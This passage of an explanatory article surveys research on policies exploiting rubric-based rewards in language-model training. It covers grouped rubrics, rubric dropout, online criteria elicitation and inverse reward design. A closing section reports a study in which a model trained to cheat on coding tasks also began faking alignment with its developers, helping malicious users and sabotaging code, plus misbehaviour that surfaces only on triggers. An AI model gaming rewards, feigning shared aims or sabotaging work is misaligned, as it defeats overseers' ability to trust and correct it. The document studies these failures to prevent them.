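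These results are only indirect evidence of less exploitation, as the researchers acknowledge, because better rubrics could improve a chatbot for other reasons. Tracking the gap between the training judge and a reference judge would have been a more direct test. The same model also serves as the attacker, the second judge, the repairer and the reviewer, so a defect it can't detect will survive every round. The method needs many model calls per prompt, but only once, before training.

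### Making criteria hold together

Even with a complete rubric, easy points can outweigh a serious error, such as a wrong drug dose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes protocol-level rubrics, which sort a prompt's criteria into two to five groups, called dimensions. For a medical emergency, these might be ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where to send the patient. An answer receives a dimension's weight only if it meets all the criteria in that dimension.

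Suppose there are nine equally weighted criteria, three in each dimension. An answer that meets two criteria in every dimension scores 6/9 under a weighted sum but 0 under the grouped rubric. An answer that meets all three in one dimension and none elsewhere scores 3/9 under both. If the criteria are independent, the benefit of improving on one is proportional to the probability that the answer meets the others in its dimension. If it has a 90 percent chance of meeting each of the other two, that probability is 81 percent. If each chance is 20 percent, the probability is only 4 percent, so improving on an easy criterion adds little to the expected score when the others in its dimension are unlikely to be met.

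Each dimension also has a failure clause, which describes an error, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the dimension's credit whatever else the answer contains. In the editing test described earlier, adding an unwarranted high-risk test did not lower the score under the weighted sum but lowered the new reward by 5.8 points. The bonus for naming an item without analysing it fell from 7.3 points to 2.2.

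The table gives results for a four-billion-parameter policy after training on medical prompts. The consensus criteria are the physicians' criteria that training didn't use, and coverage is the score on HealthBench's separate criteria for each prompt.

| Reward | Consensus criteria | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
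| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the original criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The new weights didn't help, although they tripled the value of critical criteria, removed points for formatting and penalised needless tests. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered almost nine points. Having the judge read the whole list and give one score recovered almost eleven, about as much as the protocol-level rubric, but a single overall score is harder for a person to recompute. In science, where criteria required actual derivations, neither of these simpler changes recovered more than 3.2 points, while protocol-level rubrics recovered 7.5.

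None of these rewards restored the policy's original score on the consensus criteria. The reward still adds up scores across dimensions, so extra material can still raise the total, and answers trained with protocol-level rubrics were about three times as long as the original model's. Two judges compared these answers with the original model's without using a rubric. Among comparisons with a clear winner, one judge preferred the new answers in 67 percent, while the other preferred the originals in 80 percent.

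Training the model to imitate good answers, selected by rubric score from six attempts per prompt, is much simpler and did better on the consensus criteria, scoring 66.3. Its coverage was about the same as that of protocol-level rubrics. However, it made the model worse at multiple-choice questions in medicine and science, while protocol-level rubrics left the medical score unchanged and improved the science score.

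### Fewer distinctions and costlier mistakes

GRPO learns nothing from a group of eight answers to the same prompt if they all get the same reward. When the reward is a single pass-or-fail test that the policy passes 5 percent of the time, all eight answers fail in 66 percent of groups (0.95⁸). A weighted sum over thirty criteria rarely gives all eight answers the same reward.

When the researchers merged all criteria into one dimension, between 63 and 66 percent of groups had identical rewards, and coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5, though the consensus score stayed the same. Using several dimensions reduces this problem, as does partial credit. A version that gave each dimension one of four grades scored 36.3 on the consensus criteria and 35.1 on coverage, nearly the same as the strict version, so there seems to be little reason to require all-or-nothing grading.

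Strict grouping also increases the reward a correct answer can lose when the judge misreads it. Suppose a judge recognises a met criterion 95 percent of the time. With a weighted sum, a perfect answer loses 5 percent of its reward on average. If ten criteria must all be met and the judge checks each separately, the answer loses the group's entire weight 40 percent of the time. Protocol-level rubrics avoid this compounding of errors because the judge reads one paragraph per dimension and gives a single verdict, but one wrong verdict may still remove a third of the reward.

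Another experiment suggests how much wrong rejections could matter in a strict group. The researchers added a criterion to every rubric that required the answer to stay on topic and suit the person asking. The training judge rejected 54 percent of the untrained model's answers on this criterion, and a second model considered about half of a sample of those rejections unwarranted. Training with the criterion still raised the consensus score from 36.8 to 43.1, although some improvement was likely because the criterion resembles what the consensus criteria measure. The judge scored the criterion separately, so an answer wrongly rejected on it lost only that criterion's weight. In a strict group, the answer would also have lost credit for everything else in the group.

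The grouping happens once, before training, and doesn't change the training algorithm. The researchers did not measure whether the longer descriptions made judging more expensive.

### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can learn a trick that satisfies a criterion such as "well organised" on every prompt, because that criterion is always in the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, keeping at least three. Within a step, it scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that their rewards are comparable. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

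Suppose two answers are both 4 points ahead of their group's average, one because of a single criterion worth 4 points and the other because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If dropout independently leaves out each criterion with a 50 percent chance, both leads average 2 points. The first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, so its standard deviation is 2, while the second's is 1. Dropout therefore makes the training signal noisier for answers that depend on one criterion than for answers that are better in many ways. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established explanation of their results.

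GPT-4o-mini judged Qwen3-8B's responses during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reference judge on prompts from other datasets. The table gives averages for steps 400 to 600, except for the best score, which is the highest at any point in training.

| Domain | Criteria dropped | Reference score | Best reference score | Gap between judges | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | 28.2 | 31.2 | 40.3 | 98.0 |
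| Medicine | about 50% | 30.1 | 31.5 | 38.4 | 97.6 |
| Science | none | 50.4 | 67.5 | 37.2 | 94.8 |
| Science | about 50% | 57.4 | 69.8 | 29.5 | 95.7 |

Dropout narrowed the gap by about two points in medicine and almost eight in science, but most of the gap remained. In science, the reference score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

Several results suggest that dropout doesn't reduce exploitation merely by making rewards noisy and slowing all learning, which would only postpone the problem. The training reward on the full rubric was nearly the same with and without dropout, and the difference in reference scores persisted when the researchers extended training to two full passes through the data. Reference scores were also higher with dropout when the researchers compared runs at points where the training judge gave the same amount of undeserved credit.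 In medicine, when the judge wrongly accepted 40 percent of criteria, the reference score was 31.3 with dropout and 28.5 without. In science, at 35 percent, the scores were 52.5 and 50.8.

Dropout is most useful when developers don't know when to stop training. A developer who tracked a reference judge's scores and stopped training at the peak would gain only 0.3 points from dropout in medicine and 2.3 in science.

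Nearly all the results come from single training runs, and the one experiment that was repeated did not reproduce its original gain. In the main results, the four-billion-parameter model's score in medicine rose from 23.2 to 26.2 when half the criteria were dropped, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1. The larger improvement in science is harder to attribute to chance, but it also needs repeating.

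Random dropout works less well when criteria in a rubric repeat each other. If two criteria mean the same thing, dropping each with a probability of 50 percent removes both only a quarter of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, which removes both half the time. It raised the reference score by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science for the largest model.

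Dropout adds no judge calls and takes one line of code. But it can't supply a missing criterion, and at a rate of 50 percent it leaves out a crucial safety criterion in half the steps. Yang, Guo and colleagues mention exempting such criteria but did not test this. When they dropped 60 percent of criteria, the reference score was half a point lower than without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

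### Adding criteria during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that adds criteria during training, whereas dropout only changes which existing criteria count at each step. The method compares pairs of answers and turns the differences into new criteria. If the policy starts inventing references, a comparison can reveal this and lead to a criterion against it. GRACE's new negative examples serve the same purpose for reward programs. Compared with training only on human-written rubrics, online elicitation improved results by up to 8 percentage points on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

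RubricArmor depends on predicting what a policy will exploit, while an online method can respond to what the policy actually does. But the online method reacts only after the behaviour has appeared, when the policy may already have been rewarded for it.

The rule can also drift away from what its writers intended. Suppose a person writes a rubric with a total weight of 9, and in each round a language model compares answers and adds a criterion with a weight of 1. After nine rounds, the model's criteria make up half the total weight. If the model is biased towards long answers, it may keep adding criteria such as "covers additional considerations". These would lead to longer answers and then to more comparisons of the same kind, with the training reward rising throughout.

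Comparing answers doesn't prevent exploitation, because the comparison may be biased. According to Yang, Zhang and colleagues, the online method compares the policy's answers with reference answers. These provide a stable basis for comparison if they stay fixed, but a model can still describe the differences misleadingly. A developer could reserve a fixed share of the weight for the original criteria and test each new criterion on human-labelled preference pairs. The developer would also need a test with a rubric that never changes, because scores from different stages of training would otherwise be based on different rules.

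### Treating a written reward as evidence

All these methods try to improve the rule. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, instead change how an agent interprets it. They assume that the designer had certain situations in mind and chose a reward that produces good behaviour there. The written reward is then evidence about what the designer wanted, and the agent should rely on it only as far as those situations tested it. Formally,

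P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(βV)

where V is the true return from the behaviour that the written reward produces in the designer's situations, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The agent uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the written reward to a distribution over true rewards.

In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target over dirt and grass, preferring dirt, and never thinks of lava. Suppose her reward gives 10 for the target, −1 for each dirt cell and −2 for each grass cell, and leaves lava at 0. On a new map, a short path crosses two dirt cells and two lava cells, while a detour crosses eight dirt cells. A robot that takes the reward literally scores the short path 10 − 2 = 8 and the detour 10 − 8 = 2, so it drives through the lava.

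Now suppose the robot initially considers 0, −1 and −5 equally likely values for lava. Alice's training maps contained no lava, so all three would have led to the same behaviour and the same V. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from her choice of 0, and the three values remain equally likely. It does learn from her numbers for dirt and grass, because changing them would have changed its path.

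To avoid the lava, the robot has to be cautious as well as uncertain. The average value for lava is −2, so if the robot judges each path by its average, the short path gets 10 − 2 − 4 = 4, which is better than the detour's 2. If it judges each path by the worst of the three possibilities, the short path gets 10 − 2 − 10 = −2, so the robot takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps with 5 percent lava, and their agent entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain during training but different readings for lava, which one sensor could not distinguish from the target. Alice's reward relied on one sensor. The cautious agent allowed for a reward based on the other sensor, which would have fitted the training terrain equally well, and went to a target where the two readings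 matched. The same reasoning would help with the brake light.

The method also worked when the robot had only raw measurements and no label for lava, but it was much less reliable when a classifier first forced every cell into one of the known terrain types. Writing a rule over a fixed vocabulary of events is similar, because the vocabulary may hide the fact that a situation is new.

The cautious robot can also miss rewards, since it would avoid the unfamiliar terrain even if it were a pot of gold. The researchers suggest that the agent could ask the designer about such cases. Their method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it has to solve many planning problems, which is feasible on a small grid. The cautious choice is less clear for a chatbot, since refusing to answer can also be harmful.

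### When exploitation spreads

Developers can't always remove every exploit from a training environment. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) examined what else a model learns when it uses the exploits that remain. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in some of Anthropic's real coding environments. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users, pretending to share its developers' aims and trying to sabotage code.

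Ordinary safety training on chat prompts made the model behave well in chats, but some of the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent. Preventing the cheating and using more varied safety training both helped. The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which meant changing the instructions during training to present the cheating as acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to cheat, but it misbehaved much less in other ways.

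A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions also learns to disregard what people want, while one that cheats with permission does not. The technique limits the damage from a faulty rule but doesn't fix the rule, so the developer still ends up with a model that can exploit tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this kind of misbehaviour, so that it appears only when the context contains certain triggers. A model could then pass ordinary safety tests but misbehave when a prompt resembles its training environment, so the tests should include such prompts.

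### Who compared what

The researchers who proposed each repair also ran the experiments that support it. This table shows what they compared it with.

| Repair | Main comparison | Measure | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricArmor | Other ways of generating rubrics | Preference pairs and chat benchmarks | A team led from the National University of Singapore |
| Protocol-level rubrics | Weighted sum, one overall score, imitation | Physicians' criteria and seven benchmarks | A team that included an intern at ByteDance |
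| Rubric Dropout | Weighted sum, adaptive weights | Reference judge during training | Mostly researchers at Scale AI |
| Online elicitation | Fixed rubrics written by people | Chat and science benchmarks | The method's developers |
| Inverse reward design | Taking the reward literally | Share of runs that enter lava | University of California, Berkeley |
| Inoculation prompting | The same training without the changed instructions | Tests for other misbehaviour | Anthropic |

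The adaptive weights in the third row come from POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which answers to the same prompt differ. The dropout researchers, three of whom had also worked on POW3R, tested a simplified version that recalculates the weights at every step without smoothing them. This version did worse than the plain weighted sum, with a reference score of 27.0 in medicine compared with 28.2.

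The three rubric repairs from 2026 (protocol-level rubrics, dropout and online elicitation) were not tested against each other, although Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe their protocol-level rubrics as compatible with the other two. The tests of protocol-level rubrics and dropout come closest to sharing a baseline, because both teams trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical prompts from the RubricHub collection and compared their repair with a weighted sum.

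For the eight-billion-parameter model, protocol-level rubrics improved the consensus score by 16.3 points, and dropout improved the reference score by about 2 points. These results are not enough to tell which repair works better, because the two scores measure different things. The two studies also used different training judges and reference judges, and tested on different parts of HealthBench. One trained for 300 steps with eight answers per prompt, and the other for at least 600 steps with sixteen.
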